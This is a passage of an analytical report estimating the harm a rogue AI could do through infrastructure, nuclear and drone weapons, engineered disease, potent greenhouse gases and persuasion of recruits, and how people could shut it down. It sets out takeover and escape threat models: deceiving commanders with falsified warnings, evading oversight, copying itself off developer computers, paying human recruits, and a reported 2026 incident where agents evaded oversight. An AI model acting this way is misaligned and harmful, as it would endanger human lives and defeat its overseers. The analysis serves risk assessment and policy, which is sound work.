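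A different British study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, did find that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. On the usual scale, where 100 means the expected number of deaths, one bad week could add 7 points to the whole year's index only if nearly five times the normal number of patients died that week. Somebody would have noticed that many deaths, so it is more probable that hospitals that hadn't updated their computers were struggling in other ways too.

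*Hacked to Pieces*, an American study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers many more attacks. It links 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until somebody pays.) The study compares patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with similar patients at hospitals that weren't under attack. Their death rate in hospital rose by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 21% to 36%. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, the relative increase was 36% to 55%. The version published in 2026 gives 34% to 38% overall, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

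The British and American findings don't really conflict, because an increase as large as the one McGlave and colleagues found could have happened during WannaCry without showing up in emergency-department deaths.

The American result is uncertain, though, because the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have brought forward some deaths that would have happened soon afterwards, or the wider measure may have been too noisy to show the effect. The lower estimate of 21% also narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. But in 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test, caused by a ransomware attack on its laboratory the year before, had contributed to a patient's death.

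An attack on every American hospital at once would cause roughly 4,000 to 6,000 extra deaths among inpatients. This assumes about 500,000 inpatients on an average day and a rise of 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points in their death rate. That rise comes from data on mostly older patients, so it is too high for younger ones.

On the other hand, nearby hospitals in the study took in most of the patients that the attacked hospitals turned away, with no measurable rise in deaths among their own patients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* documents that even one attack can strain neighboring hospitals. A national attack would leave no unaffected hospital nearby, and the total could be several times higher.

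### What is manual operation worth?

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the controls of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, opened the breakers at dozens of substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. It was the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. The companies stopped relying on their computers and sent crews to close the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours.

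The attackers had also ruined some of the equipment for controlling substations remotely, and parts of the system ran by hand for months. If customers had gone without power for three months until that equipment was replaced, about 570 people might have died, assuming New York's daily death rate and two or three people per customer. The real outage caused no known deaths. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that a few crews who could drive to the substations and restore power by hand prevented most of the harm.

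Manual operation also protects against repeated attacks. Once a crew has disconnected a substation from remote control, no message over the network can open its breakers again, so the attacker's daily rate of retaking equipment there falls to zero, however clever the attacker is.

It is hard to say whether utilities are losing the ability to run manually, because there seems to be no national count of those that still can. In the waterworks attacks of 2026, many of the American utilities switched to manual control and kept going, which is encouraging. In December 2025 attackers disrupted communications with about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, but the farms kept generating even though their operators couldn't control them remotely.

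The ability to run these systems by hand is probably declining over the long term. Many substations, pump houses and wells have no staff on site, and Censys notes that a mobile connection is often the best or only way to manage them. Solar panels and batteries feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can't work without software, so a crew can disconnect them but can't run them by hand. Staff who learned to operate a plant without computers are retiring. In 2019 Congress ordered a study of whether simpler, hand-operated controls could protect the most important parts of the American grid, and the FBI and EPA now urge utilities to practise manual operation routinely.

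The number of trained people may matter more than the equipment. The Ukrainian crews had a few dozen substations to visit, while the United States has roughly 55,000. Crews couldn't reach them all in six hours, and would need working phones and fuel to reach even the most important ones.

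## Which weapons could a rogue AI reach?

Unlike cars, pumps and power stations, weapons kill people when they work as intended. A rogue AI could use them to cause harm in three ways. It could take control of a weapon by breaking into the computers that run it. It could deceive the people who command a weapon into firing it. Or it could misuse a weapon that an armed force had lawfully authorised it to operate.

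Guards, locks and separate networks mainly protect against somebody taking direct command of a weapon. They protect much less against deception, and almost not at all against an AI that already has permission.

### How many nuclear warheads are ready to launch?

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to estimates in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A separate count for the Federation of American Scientists by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) is almost identical.

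| | SIPRI | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads | 12,187 | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles | 9,745 | 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | 4,012 | 3,912 |
| On high alert | 2,100 to 2,200 | About 2,100 |

The same researchers worked on both counts, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. The estimates have also become harder to check. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the two countries no longer declare official data under it.

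Between 17% and 18% of the world's warheads are on high alert, so crews could launch them at short notice. Nearly all of these are American or Russian. China has about 620 warheads but stores the vast majority separately from their launchers. SIPRI estimates that China may have deployed up to 34.

Unlike with cars, a rogue AI that reached even a few nuclear weapons would be a catastrophe. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945, about 9 to 18 times the high estimate for an attack through BMW's whole fleet. Most warheads today are several times more powerful. Princeton University researchers who simulated a war between Russia and NATO in 2019 estimated 34 million deaths in the first few hours. However, RAND researchers have judged that even a full nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone.

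### What has to happen between an order and a launch?

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. The president would normally consult military advisers and read a code from a card so that officers at a command centre could confirm who was speaking. Those officers would then send a short coded order to the crews.

To launch a land-based missile, two officers in an underground control room would compare the order with codes from a locked safe and then turn their launch keys together. Normally a second crew in another control room must do the same before the missile can fly. On a submarine, the captain and several other officers have to agree that the order is genuine. Bombers don't normally carry nuclear weapons, so ground crews would first have to fetch them from storage and load them. A land-based missile could leave its silo about five minutes after the president's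 order, and a submarine could launch its missile after about 15.

If a rogue AI broke into one computer in the missile launch chain, a launch would still require several people in different places to act, using objects that have no network connection. The AI could more easily stop a launch than cause one. In October 2010, an equipment fault cut off Air Force crews in Wyoming from 50 missiles for most of an hour, and none of the missiles launched.

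Other countries publish much less about their procedures. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. As far as outsiders know, the system leaves the final decision to a small crew in a bunker. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. If that is right, the two countries with nearly all the alert warheads have different reasons to keep people involved.

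### What have governments promised?

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The American account of the November meeting covers much more than nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI. Bessent added that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*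 (2026) reports that the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's version covers more decisions than the 2024 statement but requires less in each, since a person can be "involved" in a decision by approving whatever the software suggests.

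Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because without one, the United States and China could use identical words to justify different amounts of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes automated launch decisions as relatively easy for governments to disavow, though governments haven't formally renounced them.

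These promises make it less likely that a government will hand launch authority to an AI. But they don't protect against deception, because a president who orders a launch in response to a false warning still exercises the human control that the statements require.

### Could false information start a nuclear war?

False warnings have already reached the people who would have to respond to a nuclear attack. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with radar and satellite crews, who saw nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

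That record is fairly encouraging, but in both cases the false information came from a single source and nobody was trying to make it convincing. A rogue AI might be able to falsify several sources so that they agreed, or wait for a crisis in which an attack seemed likely. The shortage of time would also help it, since a missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president might have ten minutes to decide after the warning has been checked.

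An AI might start such a crisis without inventing an attack. US and Chinese security experts cited by The Straits Times warn that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, the country affected might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. A hotline might well help, because a government that had lost track of an AI could say so, although the other side would need to believe it.

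Software that summarises information for commanders could mislead them more gradually. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial by Daryl Kimball, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. Kimball also worries that commanders under pressure would choose from a list of responses an algorithm had written, and so never consider the options it left out.

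The American Patriot air-defence system shows how this can happen with much simpler software. Patriot batteries can identify and engage targets largely automatically while a crew supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 they shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crews could have stopped the launches, but the system had misidentified the jets as enemy missiles.

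### How many drones could an AI turn against people?

Countries make far more drones than nuclear weapons, and armed forces fit explosives to many of the drones. The most convenient comparison of output comes from US Army secretary Dan Driscoll, who was arguing in November 2025 for the US to buy many more drones.

| Country | Drones a year | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million | Output |
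| Russia | About 4 million | Output |
| China | Probably more than 8 million | Capacity, mostly in civilian factories |
| United States | About 50,000 | Purchases by the Army |

These numbers are rough. Both sides in a war have reasons to exaggerate, and Driscoll had a reason to stress the American shortfall. President Putin claimed only about 1.5 million Russian drones for 2024. The Army said it wanted to buy at least a million drones within two to three years, so the American number may soon be badly out of date.

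Nobody publishes a reliable count of the drones that can select a target without an operator. Much of what manufacturers call AI guidance keeps a drone pointed at a target that a person has already chosen, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link during the last few hundred metres. In 2025 Auterion contracted to supply Ukraine with 33,000 of these guidance kits, enough for less than 1% of the drones the country makes in a year. Other companies sell similar kits, so the total share with this guidance is larger, but the share that can also choose their own targets is probably very small. A few older weapons choose their own targets, such as Israel's Harpy, which looks for enemy radars and dives into them.

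To use most drones, then, an attacker would have to take control of them remotely while they were in the air. The small drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine typically fly for about 20 minutes and reach 10 to 20 kilometres. Soldiers keep them in boxes and fit the battery and explosive shortly before a flight. Some trail a thin optical cable instead of using a radio, so a remote attacker has no signal to take over.

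An annual output of 4 million drones is about 11,000 a day. If soldiers use them as fast as factories make them, and each flies for 20 minutes, an average of only about 150 are in the air at once. If an attacker commanded all 150 and each drone killed two people, 300 people would die. Most would be soldiers, because few civilians live that close to the front.

Hostile software that took effect only after launch would reach more drones. If it were in every drone and soldiers kept launching them all day, it would control all 11,000 launched that day. If one in five killed one person, 2,200 people would die. But soldiers whose own drones attacked them would probably stop launching within an hour or so. Ukraine also has hundreds of drone makers, so an attacker would need a flaw that most of their products shared.

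Long-range drones can strike cities more than 1,000 kilometres away, but a crew has to fuel and launch each one. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia sent about 810 drones and 13 missiles against Ukraine, a record at the time. The attack killed fewer than ten people. Air defences shot down most of the drones, and many residents were in shelters. A surprise attack by a country's own drones would probably kill more people per drone, because neither air-defence crews nor residents would be expecting it.

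Short-range weapons can also reach distant targets if people move them close first. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, had them driven close to Russian air bases and launched them remotely, without help from anyone nearby. The attack damaged or destroyed many bombers. But it took 18 months to prepare, and people had to build, load and drive the lorries. A rogue AI would have to recruit or deceive people to do this work.

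An armed force could remove these obstacles itself by buying stations that store, charge and launch drones automatically. If the drones were armed, the share of drones in a dangerous state could rise from a few in a thousand to nearly all. Software authorised to choose the drones' targets would then have most of what a rogue AI needs.

### What have audits of weapons found?

The best public evidence on whether outsiders can break into weapon systems comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that testers acting as adversaries took control of weapon systems relatively easily and worked largely undetected. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control, according to *GAO*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. Another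 system kept out remote users, but not insiders or people nearby.

The Pentagon's tests routinely found serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development. Programme officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. The known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, since the Pentagon hadn't tested every programme or tried the full range of threats.

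We can't tell from these results how many weapons an attacker could fire. GAO didn't name the systems, which included radios and satellites as well as aircraft and ships. An attacker who controlled a ship's computers might still be far from controlling its missiles. The systems were also still in development, so their makers had time to fix them. On the other hand, the testers used fairly simple tools, and the best AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than those tools.

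Progress since then has been slow. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that only one of the four services it reviewed, the Air Force, had issued service-wide guidance on putting cybersecurity requirements into contracts. GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in 2026, found that a smaller share of major programmes were completing cybersecurity assessments before key decisions than a year earlier. Among 19 programmes on a faster track, four (21%) had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before moving on, compared with three of 12 (25%) the year before. Some of the others plan to test later, but repairs get harder as a design matures.

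Most programmes also lacked a "zero trust" strategy, under which a network checks every request, even from inside. One reassuring reason programmes gave was that some weapons had no network connection.

Fewer people now check the results of the Pentagon's weapons tests. Its office for operational testing was overseeing 173 programmes in 2025 when it lost much of its civilian staff. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

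No comparable public audit covers nuclear command systems. They are older and more isolated than most weapons, and probably harder to break into, but outsiders have little way to check this.

### How far has AI got into planning and command?

Armed forces have adopted general-purpose AI much faster for planning than for firing weapons. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform called GenAI.mil to about 3 million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini model. According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), the Pentagon now uses AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and used it to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran.

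China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has gone further and said that AI directed the strikes in that war, according to The Straits Times. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and "directed" could mean anything from sorting satellite images to choosing what to bomb. Scharre and Depp describe AI as playing a supporting role.

Nuclear operations have changed less. Scharre and Depp write that these operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattacks. Kristensen and Korda say that AI now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, and that experts assume it mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring. These systems are among the most secret in the world, so that assumption could easily be wrong for at least one of the nine nuclear-armed countries.

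Ordinary weapons are becoming more autonomous. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces had not passed.

### Is the military exposure small?

Existing safeguards would probably stop a rogue AI from directly commanding large numbers of weapons. No public evidence suggests that anyone could launch a nuclear missile over a network, and several people would have to cooperate even if part of the system failed. Most drones are stored in boxes without batteries or explosives. Armed guards can shoot a person who tries to enter a weapons store, or unplug a machine that behaves strangely. The audits are a good reason to doubt that every weapon is secure, but they don't show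 that an attacker could use thousands of them at once.

Perry World House adds that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, because they have to change their training and routines as well as buy it. This gives governments time to agree on limits. The argument is good for nuclear command, where change has been slow, but weaker for planning, since millions of staff can start using a chatbot as soon as they have access.

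Deception is a much stronger reason for concern than hacking. A network with no outside connection still depends on people who read reports, and those reports increasingly pass through AI systems. If a false report persuades a commander to attack, the guards and launch crews will help carry out the order by doing their jobs. The harm then depends on which people believe the AI and how long they have to check, not on how many weapons it can reach by hacking.

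Deception is less reliable than direct control, however. An AI that fools a general once may provoke a terrible attack, but it can't count on fooling the same general again, and it can't control what the other side does. A nuclear war might also destroy the power stations and data centres the AI runs on. Deceiving commanders could therefore kill more people than any attack on cars or waterworks without giving the AI lasting control.

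A rogue AI could get lasting control more easily from weapons that people had authorised it to operate. Few such weapons exist today, and they need soldiers to load, fuel and repair them. If armed forces buy millions of drones that charge and launch themselves, and use similar AI models to direct them, a flaw shared by those models could turn much of the arsenal against its owners. The people trying to stop the AI would then be unable to use those drones.

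## Which harms do not depend on the machines it controls?

The estimates for cars, robots and drones all start from the number of machines an AI controls, so an AI that controlled only a few could do little harm of that kind. But a rogue AI with very little reach could still cause harm through a disease, which spreads from person to person without any computer, or through someone who does what it asks and may need only a phone.

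### Harms that multiply

Deaths from hijacked machines rise in proportion to the attacker's reach, but deaths from a contagious disease depend much less on it because each infected person infects others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person infects two more over five days and nobody takes precautions. Starting from 10 people, a single round of infections reaches 100 million after about 116 days. Starting from 1,000, it takes about 83 days. Infecting 100 times as many people at the start brings the disaster forward by about a month but hardly changes its size.

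Epidemiologists have a standard equation for the share of a population, z, that an unchecked epidemic eventually infects:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Here R is the number of people each infected person infects at the beginning, when nobody is immune. If R is 2, about 80% of people eventually catch the disease. If R is 1.1, about 18% do, and if it is below 1, the outbreak dies out. The number of people infected at the start doesn't appear in the equation, and neither does any number of machines. With R at 2 and a disease that kills 1% of those it infects, about 66 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die. (The equation assumes that everyone mixes evenly, so it somewhat overstates the spread of a real epidemic.)

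Switching off the AI wouldn't end such an outbreak, but people could still end it by changing their behavior. If R is 2, they would have to cut the contacts that spread the disease by more than half, and a very deadly disease would give them a strong reason to do so.

Computer worms such as WannaCry also spread, but only among machines that share a flaw. A nuclear crisis that begins with a false warning is more like an epidemic, because each side's launches can provoke the other to launch more.

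### RAND's test of extinction

Could harms of this kind kill everyone? Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND paper on robots, examined the question with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would refute this. They preferred this test to another estimate of probability because they doubted that such estimates, which often fall between 0% and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of society that left survivors didn't count.

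They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

**Nuclear war.** RAND considered three routes to nuclear use: a government could give AI a role in its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could gain control of the weapons without permission. RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

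That conclusion rests on the limits of the weapons as well as the safeguards around them. Even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus warheads, people live in too many places for it to target them all. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Explosions over the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The meteor comparison is the weakest of these arguments, because nobody knows how little ash would be enough to kill every human.

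The team was least certain about disease. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat and says it is probably possible to design one with nearly 100% lethality. But in the report, the team couldn't determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, and couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would inevitably isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill the people in them by other means.

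**Climate change.** Ordinary global warming, even if an AI accelerated it, would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The authors call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but add that it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

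This harm doesn't multiply, since doubling the warming would take more gas, but it continues long after the emissions stop. It would also be hard to prepare in secret. The quantity of gas needed is smaller than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, as Vermeer points out, but plastic is one of the world's largest industries. In 2018 scientists reported that monitoring stations had detected an unexpected rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of a single banned gas. If an AI produced 300 million tonnes over 20 years and only 1% leaked, the leak would be more than ten times as large, so the stations would probably detect it. But scientists reported the banned emissions about five years after they began, so detection might not be quick.

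### What would the AI need?

In all three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective of killing everyone, because none of the scenarios could happen by accident
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
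- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. Running without people is the hardest requirement to meet today. The authors write that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then be unable to pursue the survivors.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report also judged that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI systems would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out before the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that agents could already evade some oversight and get into real systems. The attack didn't show that they could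 keep operating against people determined to stop them.

### How many people would survive?

Vermeer's article uses a calculation to show how hard it would be to cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The table repeats the calculation for other death rates.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors, out of 8.2 billion |
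|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99994% | About 5,000 |

To leave only 5,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people, even if everybody were exposed. An island that kept the disease out would lose nobody to it, no matter how lethal the disease was.

But the survivors wouldn't necessarily be safe. If 820,000 people survived, spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 left, with no hospital and little chance of restoring the water supply. The RAND report accepts that a smaller and poorer population could die out in the next natural disaster. It also notes that an adversary might combine methods, so that no single one would need to be as deadly.

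Some forecasts also suggest that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to cause human extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the results of a forecasting tournament to estimate this probability. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, implied a probability of 0.2%, while those by experts in the field implied 3.9%. The tournament asked about engineered pandemics in general, so these figures may be too low for a pandemic started by a hostile AI that kept looking for survivors.

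RAND's finding is therefore fairly good evidence that extinction would be hard to cause, but it doesn't show that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and RAND doesn't claim that it does. Vermeer himself calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic". RAND gives no probability that an AI would kill a billion people, or half of humanity, because it didn't investigate either.

An AI would also have to do less to cause those outcomes. It wouldn't have to pursue isolated communities, and if it was indifferent to its own survival, it wouldn't have to keep running without people. A failed attempt to cause human extinction could still kill billions.

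Nor does survival settle whether the outcome would be decisive. Suppose that 90% of humanity died and the data centres stopped because nobody was left to run them. The 820 million survivors, roughly as many people as were alive in the middle of the eighteenth century, would have lost most of modern civilisation but would be free of the AI. That would be severe. If the AI had robots that could maintain its power stations, the same death toll could be decisive. (The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that killing everyone is the wrong test in any case, since an AI could take control with far fewer deaths.)

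### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

An AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to make a disease, according to the RAND paper, and such robots don't yet exist. So the practical question for now is how much AI could add to what people can do in a laboratory.

The best public evidence is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

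The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

The trial mainly measured whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

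Other measures were more favourable to AI. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the models gave wrong answers to some of the harder technical questions, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

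The trial suggests that mid-2025 models didn't turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. But those models are more than a year old, and no comparable trial has tested their successors. The trial also didn't test how much the models could help experts. A rogue AI could look for trained people to deceive or pay, whereas the models in the trial only answered the questions that beginners thought to ask.

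AI developers set their own thresholds for how much a model could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July, when it first treated a model as having "High" capability in biology. In February 2026, Anthropic applied the same safeguards to Claude Opus 4.6, which it judged to be below its next threshold, where a model could substantially help a state weapons programme. That month, OpenAI again used its "High" biology classification, for GPT-5.3-Codex.

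These ratings are compatible with the trial's results. The companies adopted them as precautions, based largely on tests of knowledge and planning, and the trial was too small to show that the precautions were unnecessary. The safeguards mostly control what customers can ask, so they would do much less against a rogue AI that had copied itself onto computers outside the developer's control.

### How persuasive is AI?

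An AI that can't act physically could get people to act for it. The harm would depend on how many people it could contact, what share of them would act, and how much damage each could do. The best measurements so far concern people's opinions and small donations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again.

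The human persuaders ranged from ordinary volunteers to champion debaters, and the best could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted people's agreement, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and the AI's lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
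| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

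In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September, typically about 10 months after the conversation, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

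### How many people could it talk to?

OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If an AI could speak freely to all of them and one in a million did something violent for it, that would be 800 people.

The 800 million figure counts the people exposed, though, and a rogue AI might reach almost none of them. It wouldn't automatically control a company's chatbot conversations with its customers. If it did and asked every customer to help with an attack, hundreds of millions would refuse and many would tell someone. A careful AI would approach far fewer people, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging services' identity checks could keep it from reaching even those.

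### From a donation to an act of violence

The donation experiment is weak evidence about recruiting people for violence. Participants gave away money that the researchers had just given them, so the most anyone could lose was £1. Most people already approve of the cause. A donor doesn't risk prison, injury or the contempt of friends, and only has to decide once. A serious attack usually takes preparation, which leaves time for the effect of a conversation to fade and for the person to have second thoughts.

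Even within the study's own field, changing people's opinions doesn't guarantee changing their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the two were unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

The donation result could also make recruitment look harder than it is, because it is an average over ordinary people and a recruiter needs only a few unusual ones. In December 2021 a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend had encouraged him. He was mentally ill and had apparently been considering an attack before he created the chatbot, so the case shows only that software much cruder than today's could encourage someone who was already close to violence.

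Some people who can't be persuaded to cause harm may do it for money. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that was supplying Ukraine. Russia's Wagner Group had recruited their ringleader through the messaging app Telegram. The police caught the men, but only after the fire. A rogue AI with stolen funds could plausibly make similar offers, and the people who accepted might never learn who was paying them.

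Recruiting people would still leave an AI far from able to carry out mass killing. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money. Its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people at the time. An AI might supply some of the expertise that the cult lacked, but it would still depend on its recruits' practical skill and on nobody reporting them, and better arguments would help little with either.

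## How could people regain control, and at what cost?

Every AI runs on computers, which need electricity. People could therefore contain a rogue AI, even one more intelligent than they are, by cutting it off from the computers, networks, power and machines it needs to act. Their success would depend on where the AI was running, who controlled the equipment there, and how much cutting it off would harm the equipment's other users.

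### Who can switch off what an AI needs?

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need in order to operate worldwide. He thinks some of them alone might be enough for an AI to survive in one region.

| What the AI needs | Who can switch it off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The companies that run them and their staff on site | Finding out which ones the AI is using |
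| Networks | Internet providers, mobile operators and cable owners | Thousands of owners, many of them abroad |
| Robots | Manufacturers, mobile operators and owners | Some machines keep moving without a connection |
| Production, such as chip factories | Factory owners and workers | Existing chips keep working for years |
| Power | Grid operators and utilities | Backup generators, and harm to everyone else |

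Shutting down a data centre would immediately stop the copies of an AI running there, while closing every chip factory wouldn't affect an AI that was already running. The most advanced models need a lot of specialised hardware, most of which is in data centres, so these are the best place to start.

The staff inside a data centre have the most direct control over it. A utility can cut off its grid power, but the centre's own generators will usually keep it running for a day or more. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to have equipment that can cut their grid demand in an emergency. Legislators wrote the law for power shortages, and a site can comply by switching to its generators, so the law wouldn't stop an AI quickly.

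Knowing which data centres to shut down is harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single button can shut down powerful AI systems, because they run across many computers. In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, even though they were running on computers it controlled.

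### From one building to the whole grid

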